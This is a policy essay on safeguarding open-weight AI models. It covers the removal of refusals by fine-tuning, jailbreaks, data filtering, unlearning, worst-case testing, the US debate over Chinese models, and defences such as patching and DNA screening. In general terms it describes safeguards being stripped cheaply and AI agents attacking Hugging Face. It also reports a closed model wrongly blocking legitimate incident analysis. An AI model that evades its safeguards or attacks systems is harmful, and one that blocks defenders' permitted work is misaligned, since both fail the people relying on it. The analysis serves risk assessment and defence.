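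*The Safety Gap Toolkit* offers a way to measure how much a model's apparent safety depends on removable parts:

safety gap = dangerous capability without safeguards − dangerous capability with safeguards

Z.AI's GLM-5.2 probably has a small gap because its safeguards did so little. The Next Web reported that the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Better refusals in GLM-5.2 would have deterred casual misuse, particularly on Z.AI's own service, but would have made much less difference to an attacker with the weights. For an open-weight model, the capability score therefore matters more than the refusal rate.

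Safeguards on closed models can also fail badly. The Next Web reported that the non-profit FAR.AI had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But those companies can patch the versions they host.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learns how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals should not give users that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons.

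The researchers used a language model to draw up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 biology papers. They kept every training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 91% of the total. The stricter filter discarded the rest. The looser filter used a small classifier to check the suspicious documents in the data for the last stage of training, which cut the share of that data discarded from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

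The researchers measured the effect of filtering with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons work. When the models had to answer without seeing the four options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge and reasoning.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing material but still knew much less of it than the unfiltered model. Earlier methods had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

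This is a large improvement, but the attack still took little compute. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8), or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 chip can do in about nine hours. According to the survey, even attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, but nobody has established how big.

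Another weakness of the filtered models was that they could use the missing information to answer if the prompt included it, for example in a textbook passage. In 2025 the researchers thought this mattered little, since someone who could find the passage could also read it. O'Brien (2026) has since changed position because models now do long tasks by themselves, and one that can read a paper and act on it may greatly help someone who could not have followed the paper alone. O'Brien now thinks the original work was too optimistic and that filtering by itself is not enough.

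A reader of O'Brien's post suggested that a model good at scientific reasoning might still work out the missing knowledge from ordinary physics, chemistry or biology. Small models probably can't do this. The survey lists as an open problem how large a model would have to be before it could.

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. O'Brien notes that Anthropic reached similar conclusions with a different method in 2025, while OpenAI reported that filtering did not work on gpt-oss. The survey suggests that filtering works best when a developer removes data on a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or for habits such as rudeness. But developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so their results are hard to compare.

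### Filtering out hacking

If Carlini and colleagues are right that hacking ability comes from general programming skill, it should be harder to filter out than biological knowledge. Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro supports this. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

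*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect. For each task, the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the version Moonshot released.

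Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which would only slightly hinder an attacker with several targets. The released model was still better at these tasks than Kimi K3, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). These are Moonshot's own figures, but AISI's tests also suggest that the released model remained good at hacking. AISI found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5, although neither model completed the hardest simulated network.

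Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Moonshot's test was therefore not a fair trial of filtering data from the start of training. Filtering K3's original training data might have worked better, but Moonshot would have had to repeat the most expensive part of the training, and the model might have become worse at programming.

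### Removing knowledge afterwards

A developer could avoid retraining by removing knowledge of a subject from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Some methods train the model to do badly on the subject. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles its internal signals when the subject comes up.

Unlearning works well in ordinary use but not after tampering. Developers of unlearning methods often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but according to the survey, even the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also undo the protection. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. This suggests that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge rather than removed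 it.

Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering, since it stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues therefore combined the two, which worked better than either alone. But no defence they tried withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then gave it the relevant documents.

Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures instead. So far, the models do not reliably repeat the false information when a question is worded differently, and the training can damage their knowledge of related subjects.

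### Training a model to resist alteration

In tamper-resistant training, a developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. But the model learns to resist only the kinds of attack the developer has simulated. The training is also expensive and can make the model less fluent, which is why O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, one of the best-known methods.

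| Safeguard | What it changes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring | Nothing in the model | The user does not run them |
| Trained refusals | How the model responds | Dozens of steps of fine-tuning |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | How easily the model can use or regain knowledge | At best, several hundred steps in outside tests |
| Filtered training data | What the model learns | Held for 10,000 steps in small models, but fails if the user supplies the information |

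No safeguard can withstand unlimited fine-tuning, because an attacker could eventually retrain the whole model. The realistic aim is to make tampering take almost as much effort as building a model from scratch. A safeguard that can be defeated in nine hours on one chip falls far short of that.

Developers have had little commercial reason to work on the problem. The survey examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some companies may have done more than they documented, but O'Brien's impression in late 2026 was that developers had barely begun to invest in even the simplest approach.

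### Testing for the worst case

Attackers can alter an open-weight model, so a test of the original version may badly understate the danger. In 2025, before deciding whether to release the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI made the most dangerous version of the model it could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained two versions that OpenAI did not release, one on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and the other on hacking competitions.

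OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for these tests, one of which was whether an attacker could raise the larger model to the level of danger that OpenAI calls "High". The company's safety advisers concluded that an attacker could not, even with OpenAI's own training methods. The altered models did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was also below the High level.

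The other question was whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that gpt-oss might add slightly to those abilities but did not consider the increase substantial, and OpenAI published the weights.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call the approach sensible but object that it compares the model with "a moving target", relies on OpenAI's internal standards and had no outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable tests.

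OpenAI did ask outsiders to review its work. METR (2025) examined the method for testing biological, chemical and cyber risks, but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it, and had no power to stop the release.

Worst-case testing is still the best evidence a developer can offer before publishing weights, and it would be more useful if other developers did it too. The March 2026 survey identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests. DeepSeek has since promised to test its models without their external filters, which is a weaker check because it leaves out fine-tuning.

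Even a careful developer can underestimate the worst case. Attackers can alter a model in ways other than fine-tuning, such as by merging it with another model, and the survey found no agreement on which alterations a test should include. OpenAI's conclusion applied to what its researchers could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but users can still download the same weights as tools improve.

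Keeping track of altered models is another unsolved problem. Thousands may appear on Hugging Face in a day, and nobody has a practical way to test them all or work out which original each came from. Developers can hide an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in a model's weights, but common changes such as fine-tuning or compression can erase it.

### How small steps add up

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what would happen anyway:

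marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If criminals can already download an equally capable model, blocking a new one protects nobody and deprives honest users of it.

But a series of releases can add a lot even if each one adds very little. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 out of 100 on a hacking test, and every company considers an increase of three points negligible. The first company releases a model that scores 53, which becomes the new baseline, so the next company can release one that scores 56. After ten releases the best open model scores 80, and no company has broken its own rule. DeepSeek's policy has the same weakness.

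The result also depends on which models a company chooses for comparison. Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with K3.1 Pro, and argued that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But the public versions of the strongest closed models block requests to write exploits, so a criminal could not get the same help from them. It is fairer to compare K3.1 Pro with what an attacker can actually use, and by that measure it probably added much more than Moonshot's argument implies.

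Moonshot also argues that capabilities should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, for example by letting them check old software that nobody has reviewed for years. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents in July, thinks that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot, The Next Web reported. A small increase in capability is therefore safer if defenders have had time to adapt to the previous one, but the usual marginal-risk test does not check this.

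One solution is to add a fixed limit that does not rise when another company releases a stronger model. OpenAI's High level was such a limit for gpt-oss, though a company can revise its own limits. Developers could also compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date, so that small increases are counted together.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Government AI institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would set danger thresholds, and developers would test their models against these thresholds. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeded a threshold but was still valuable to science, its developer could let only verified researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other users could experiment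 with the model on a secure computer without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

Verified downloads rely on every recipient keeping the weights safe. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Having researchers use the model on a secure computer avoids this problem, but it gives them less freedom and costs money.

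Technical methods of partial release are not ready for frontier models. A developer could keep part of a model on its own servers and publish the rest, but attackers can reconstruct small missing parts, and the constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only on requests the developer has approved and encrypted. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

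A simpler method is to offer hosted access first and publish the weights later. Moonshot already does this on a small scale. It put K3.1 Pro online on 24 October and published the weights 11 days later. A similar interval with Kimi K3 in July gave UK AISI and CAISI enough time to run their first tests. A longer delay would give testers time to fine-tune the model and let the developer watch for unexpected uses, though a careful attacker would probably wait for the weights. The delay would protect people only if a bad result could lead the developer to withhold or change the model.

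## Can a government restrict a model after its weights are published?

A government can stop its own agencies, and probably most large companies under its jurisdiction, from using a published model, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. Washington debated a ban on Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and was still debating it when the company published the weights on 27 July. The main federal order issued since K3's release binds only civilian agencies and names DeepSeek, not Moonshot. A wider ban would keep many ordinary businesses from using these models, but it would do much less to stop a criminal, who needs one copy and somewhere to run it.

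### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Parts of the Trump administration had wanted to restrict Chinese models since 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). They considered an official warning about Chinese developers, supply-chain rules, and an executive order making American hosts liable for security breaches. Officials who favoured light regulation stopped all these plans, but K3 revived them.

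Another option was the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires a licence for exports to the companies on it. Listing a company would not directly stop Americans from downloading its models, because a download is an import. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) noted that the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs GLM-5.2, a model from Z.AI, which is already on the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, the administration had not listed any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

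Officials justified restrictions partly by accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denies this. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Lambert's view that the timeline left Fable 5 little chance to influence Moonshot's K3. Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out. That is too little time to train a model of K3's size, but perhaps enough for some late fine-tuning.

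Much of the industry opposed a ban. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that Microsoft organised a letter in favour of open weights, dated 24 July, which had 235 signatories by early August. Google and OpenAI signed although they mostly sell closed models. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

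### What has become binding

The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. It does not cover national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. The order is dated 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), but the public notice appeared only on 20 October. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Some states have similar bans for government devices.

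The administration has also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters in November (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The plan would pressure companies without banning the models, but it was unclear whether it would become a formal rule.

### The House report

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party used three American companies as case studies:

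- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

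According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report also found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model many times while another runs a single copy for millions of customers. But given the case studies, there is little doubt that use of Chinese models is substantial.

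The two chairmen compared the trend to the spread of Huawei's cheap network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Their 12 non-binding recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording a model's origin, and regular tests of Chinese models. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

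Smalley (2026) wrote in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the three companies immediately responded to the news site The Record. However, Airbnb and DoorDash had told investigators that they paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. The committees accepted that running models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

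DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei, because the company could switch models almost immediately in most cases, although replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. The Chinese government also cannot switch off a model that runs on an American server, although it could withhold the next version under its new export rules. The chairmen's concern about traceability is more convincing, since a company may not know that a tool it buys contains a Chinese model.

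### Misuse and dependence are different problems

A government needs to restrict models by capability if it wants to prevent misuse, and by country of origin if it wants to reduce dependence on a rival. An American model that writes exploits is as useful to a criminal as a Chinese one. A Chinese model that summarises calls for Airbnb may create dependence without helping anyone carry out an attack.

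The House report notes that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.AI's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. That is a good reason to worry about misuse, but stopping Airbnb from using Qwen would not make Z.AI's model harder to get.

An American open-weight initiative would give businesses an alternative to Qwen, but it could put another capable hacking model on the internet unless someone tested it before release. The administration's voluntary review currently exempts open models. Mandatory tests for all capable models, which both Amodei and *Regulate, Don't Ban* support, would address misuse but leave companies free to depend on any Chinese model that passed.

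Restrictions based on a model's origin are better suited to concerns about hidden flaws. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when prompts mentioned topics sensitive to Beijing. Such flaws endanger the company using the model, so barring power stations and defence contractors from using it can reduce the danger even if other people still have the weights.

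### What a government can still reach

Most businesses get their models through companies that a government can regulate.

| Point of control | What a rule could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Make American sites such as Hugging Face remove the weights | Private copies, foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
| Cloud hosts | Forbid American providers to offer the model | Foreign hosts, and customers who secretly load the model onto rented chips |
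| Government contractors | Keep the model out of federal work | Companies that do not sell to the government |
| Other businesses | Forbid commercial use or require disclosure | Hidden use, and altered models of unclear origin |
| Payments | Block money to the developer | People who use the free weights without paying |

The Commerce Department already has a programme for restricting technology from foreign adversaries, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two ways to use it. In 2024 Commerce banned sales of antivirus software from one Russian company, Kaspersky. In 2025 it banned a whole category of Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars. A similar rule for AI could stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services. Naming the developer or the category would work better than naming a model, since Moonshot published the weights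 of K3.1 Pro only 100 days after those of K3.

Payments matter more for K3 than for most free models. Its licence requires any company that sells hosted access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the Treasury forbade dealings with Moonshot, large American hosts could not lawfully make that agreement. A small company running K3 for its own staff would not need one.

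### Would a ban keep most users away?

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the best case for banning models that fail safety tests. People usually download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, all of which American law can reach. After a ban, a dangerous model would be available only through illegal channels, where ordinary companies would not want to look for it. MacCarthy compares this to gun laws, which can improve public safety even though some criminals keep their guns.

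This is probably right about businesses. Few companies would risk prosecution to save money on customer service, and K3 is too large for most people to run at home. A ban might also discourage opportunistic criminals, who tend to avoid extra effort while old methods still work.

Private copies are harder to control. K3 is 1.4 terabytes, so it fits on an ordinary two-terabyte drive and can be downloaded in a little over three hours at one gigabit a second. Someone who downloaded it before a ban could run it offline, where no regulator would see it, or share it over a file-sharing network. They could also fine-tune and rename it to make its origin hard to establish. The comparison with guns fails here because police reduce the number of guns in circulation each time they seize one, but anyone with a surviving copy of a model can replace all the copies police delete.

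A ban would also leave foreign hosts in place. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that within a day of K3's public release, Alibaba's cloud unit and a computing platform using Huawei's chips had made their systems work with it. An attacker can therefore rent the model from a provider that needs neither American chips nor American permission. MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts and users are the main weakness of a ban and proposes cooperation with China, which already works with American police against online scam centres. Cooperation might help against criminals both governments want to catch, but not against hackers who work for either government.

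Blocking a model on government computers can protect government data, but it doesn't stop attackers from using the model elsewhere. Three South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The ministries' block was not meant to prevent such an attack, and a ban on private use in South Korea would not have helped if the attacker was abroad.

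A ban would also affect defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with an American closed model. The model's safeguards misclassified the work as hacking and blocked it, so the company used GLM-5.2. A law could exempt security researchers, but a company under attack cannot wait for a permit.

### What export law leaves out

American export rules exclude most unclassified software and technology that is already available to the public without limits on passing it on. If this exclusion covers K3's weights, an American who sends them to a friend abroad needs no licence. The exclusion makes practical sense because the friend can download the same file, but it also means that publishing a dangerous model can remove it from export control.

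The US Commerce Department can make exceptions that keep some published files under export control. Since 2020, it has done this for files that let a 3D printer or similar machine make certain gun parts. A similar exception for dangerous weights could require American developers and download sites to get a licence before offering them to foreigners, but it would have little effect on the website of a Chinese developer such as Moonshot.

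The government needs a different power to restrict what Americans download for themselves. Commerce's supply-chain programme gets its authority mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the sanctions statute that exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to stop the first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. It is unsettled whether the exemption also covers a file of model weights.

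Congress could settle the question with a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, mainly because TikTok collected a great deal of data about Americans that China might obtain. The same argument would support a ban on DeepSeek's app, but it is much weaker for a model that runs on an American server and sends no data to China.

### Is a model's code protected speech?

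Any American law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper about it. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence, and in 1995 he sued.

In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999, a federal appeals panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, because officials could refuse a licence under vague standards, with no firm deadline and no proper court review. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000 before the court could rule,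 so the case left no binding precedent from the appeals court. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government may sometimes regulate code because of what it does.

The controls had also become hard to defend in practice. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors. Supporters of the encryption program PGP had printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe could then scan the code. A ban on Chinese weights could likewise burden Americans while foreigners used the same models freely. But encryption mostly protects data, so its spread did less harm than the spread of a model that can attack computers might.

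The legal analogy is also incomplete. Bernstein wrote his code partly to explain an idea to other cryptographers, who could read it. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can read them in the same way. Weights are closer to the object code that a computer runs, and the *Bernstein* panel did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code. A court could still find that a ban limits speech, because researchers exchange and study weights, and people use models to write and to get information. Americans who use or host Moonshot's models have First Amendment rights even though Moonshot, in China, does not.

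A later case suggests that a narrow ban might survive. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order forbidding a website to post or link to it, because the order targeted what the program did. The court upheld the order even though many other people had already copied the program. The same reasoning could support a law against publishing or hosting models that exceed a set threshold for helping to make biological weapons, especially if the law gave officials a deadline and developers a right of appeal.

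A ban based on a model's political answers would be much harder to defend. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends that testing standards measure security flaws and agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. The government can consider such results when it buys software for itself. But banning a model for repeating Beijing's views would raise much the same objection as a law the Supreme Court struck down in 1965, which made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

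## What protects people once a capability has spread?

Once anyone can use a dangerous capability, safety depends mainly on how well people have prepared, for example by fixing software flaws or checking who orders dangerous DNA. Limits on distribution give people time to prepare. For hacking, that time was about seven months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the release of the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a comparable model, in November. Seven months is long enough to fix a serious flaw, but probably not every flaw that AI can find, and many organisations install fixes late or never.

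### Adaptation buffers

The time available for preparation is what Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls an "adaptation buffer". Helen Toner is an AI policy researcher and a former member of OpenAI's board. In Toner's account, the buffer begins when experts can clearly see that a capability is coming:

adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date when the capability is clearly foreseeable

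The buffer can therefore be longer than the capability lag, which begins only when a leading model has the ability. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

Toner accepts that terrorists or criminals could use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, but doubts that governments can keep a given level of capability scarce for long, because it keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first monitor a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

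Toner still supports modest delays, such as the usual wait before an open equivalent of a new model appears, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting people start preparing earlier.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) similarly expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan make the case more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, defining resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They consider restriction brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

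Their main historical example is automated tools for finding software flaws. A fuzzer, for instance, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. Anyone can download such tools, which have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had fuller access to their own systems. This history is encouraging, but a person usually still has to work out how to exploit a crash found by a fuzzer, whereas Mythos Preview could find a flaw and write the exploit too.

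The main objection is that some attacks may develop too quickly for any defence. Toner concedes that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time to prepare. Several dangers could also arrive within a few years, during economic or political turmoil, and Toner does not "particularly like our chances" if that happens. These risks are a good reason to value delay, but they do not make indefinite restriction more achievable.

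### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

In cybersecurity, defenders with early access to a model have to finish several steps before attackers get something similar. The model finds a possible flaw, and someone confirms that it is real and judges how serious it is. The software's maintainers write and test a patch. Then everyone who uses the software has to install the patch.

AI has sped up the first step most. ThreatCluster's *AI Companies Urged to Enhance Role in CVE Program Amid Rising Vulnerabilities* gives a count from the CVE programme, which assigns a number to each publicly known flaw. People had reported 18,274 flaws in 2026 by about April, 27.9% (roughly 4,000) more than a year earlier. Mythos Preview probably accounts for few of these, since maintainers usually keep a flaw secret until they have a patch.

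Triage and patching have not kept up with the discovery of vulnerabilities. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's findings, maintainers had patched very few of them. AI CERTs, a certification company, later wrote that only 1,752 of Anthropic's findings had been fully triaged (confirmed and ranked by people) and that thousands were waiting. That figure is second-hand, but it suggests that a backlog forms before anyone starts writing patches.

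A common disclosure timetable gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps take. Google's Project Zero normally gives maintainers 90 days to patch a flaw and users another 30 days to install the patch before publishing the details, a total of 120 days. With a lag of six to seven months (about 180 to 210 days), defenders would need to find and confirm a flaw within the first 60 to 90 days for the whole process to finish in time.

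Many organisations take longer than this timetable allows. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as the gateways that let staff connect from home, and fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year. Many of the others probably remained unfixed for longer than the lag between closed and open models.

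Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Security researchers report that AI can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit within hours (The Next Web, *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*, 2026). GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed that an open-weight model can do this kind of work. Once attackers have such a model, an organisation that takes a month to install a patch is exposed for most of that month, even if the maintainers learned of the flaw early. Automatic updates may therefore protect more people than a few extra weeks of restriction.

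### The American clearinghouse

The US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, on 14 July 2026, under the executive order of 2 June. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains how Gold Eagle works. AI developers and critical infrastructure operators can voluntarily submit software flaws that AI has found. Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates, and passes confirmed flaws to the software's suppliers through an existing disclosure system at Carnegie Mellon University. It also ranks the flaws by urgency and coordinates scanning so that companies don't spend money searching the same code.

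Ranking flaws may be the programme's most useful function. Suppose maintainers receive 1,000 confirmed flaws and can patch 100 a month. Patching them all would take ten months, which is longer than the lag. If only 150 would let an attacker take over an important system, the maintainers could patch those first, in six weeks. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for this kind of "ruthless prioritization" in August. The experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but agreed that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

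There is little evidence so far of results from Gold Eagle. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said the programme had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. The administration does not appear to have published any since, so outsiders can't tell how many patches the programme has produced or whether companies would have made them anyway. The programme also does not seem to have the power to make a company fix a flaw.

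It also depends on companies being willing to share embarrassing information. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, that a bank reporting its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share some kinds of cyber information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Lawyers were also unsure whether the law covered everything Gold Eagle does.

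A store of unpatched flaws would also be very valuable to an attacker, and the White House did not explain at launch how it would protect one. Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that, by December, the heads of several financial regulators were defending their own security to Congress after a breach of a Treasury system. No public evidence links the breach to Gold Eagle, but it gives companies reason to ask how the Treasury stores their reports.

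### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who learns from an AI model how to make a virus may still need to buy pieces of its genetic material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence a customer requests with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If a company finds a match, an employee checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the material, and the company can refuse the order or alert the authorities. This screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a model, a textbook or a colleague.

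American rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have worked through research funding, and sellers have had no general duty to screen. Under a 2024 framework, scientists with federal money were to buy only from companies that screen. The framework did not cover buyers without federal funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to make screening compulsory.

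The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, but it won't become law until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Many large sellers choose to screen through an industry group whose members claim about 80% of the market, but an attacker can look for a seller in the other 20%.

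Companies that screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. In a test made public in 2024, researchers led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, disguising them with simple tricks such as splitting the sequence and attaching harmless DNA to the pieces. Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped the fragments. Screening would have worked better if the companies had compared orders, because each saw only part of the plan.

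AI creates another weakness in screening because it can redesign a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but the toxin may still work. Researchers led by Microsoft tested this on a computer with 72 dangerous proteins and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. Many of the redesigned versions got past the screening software. The researchers warned the software's suppliers before publishing, and the suppliers updated their tools, which still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

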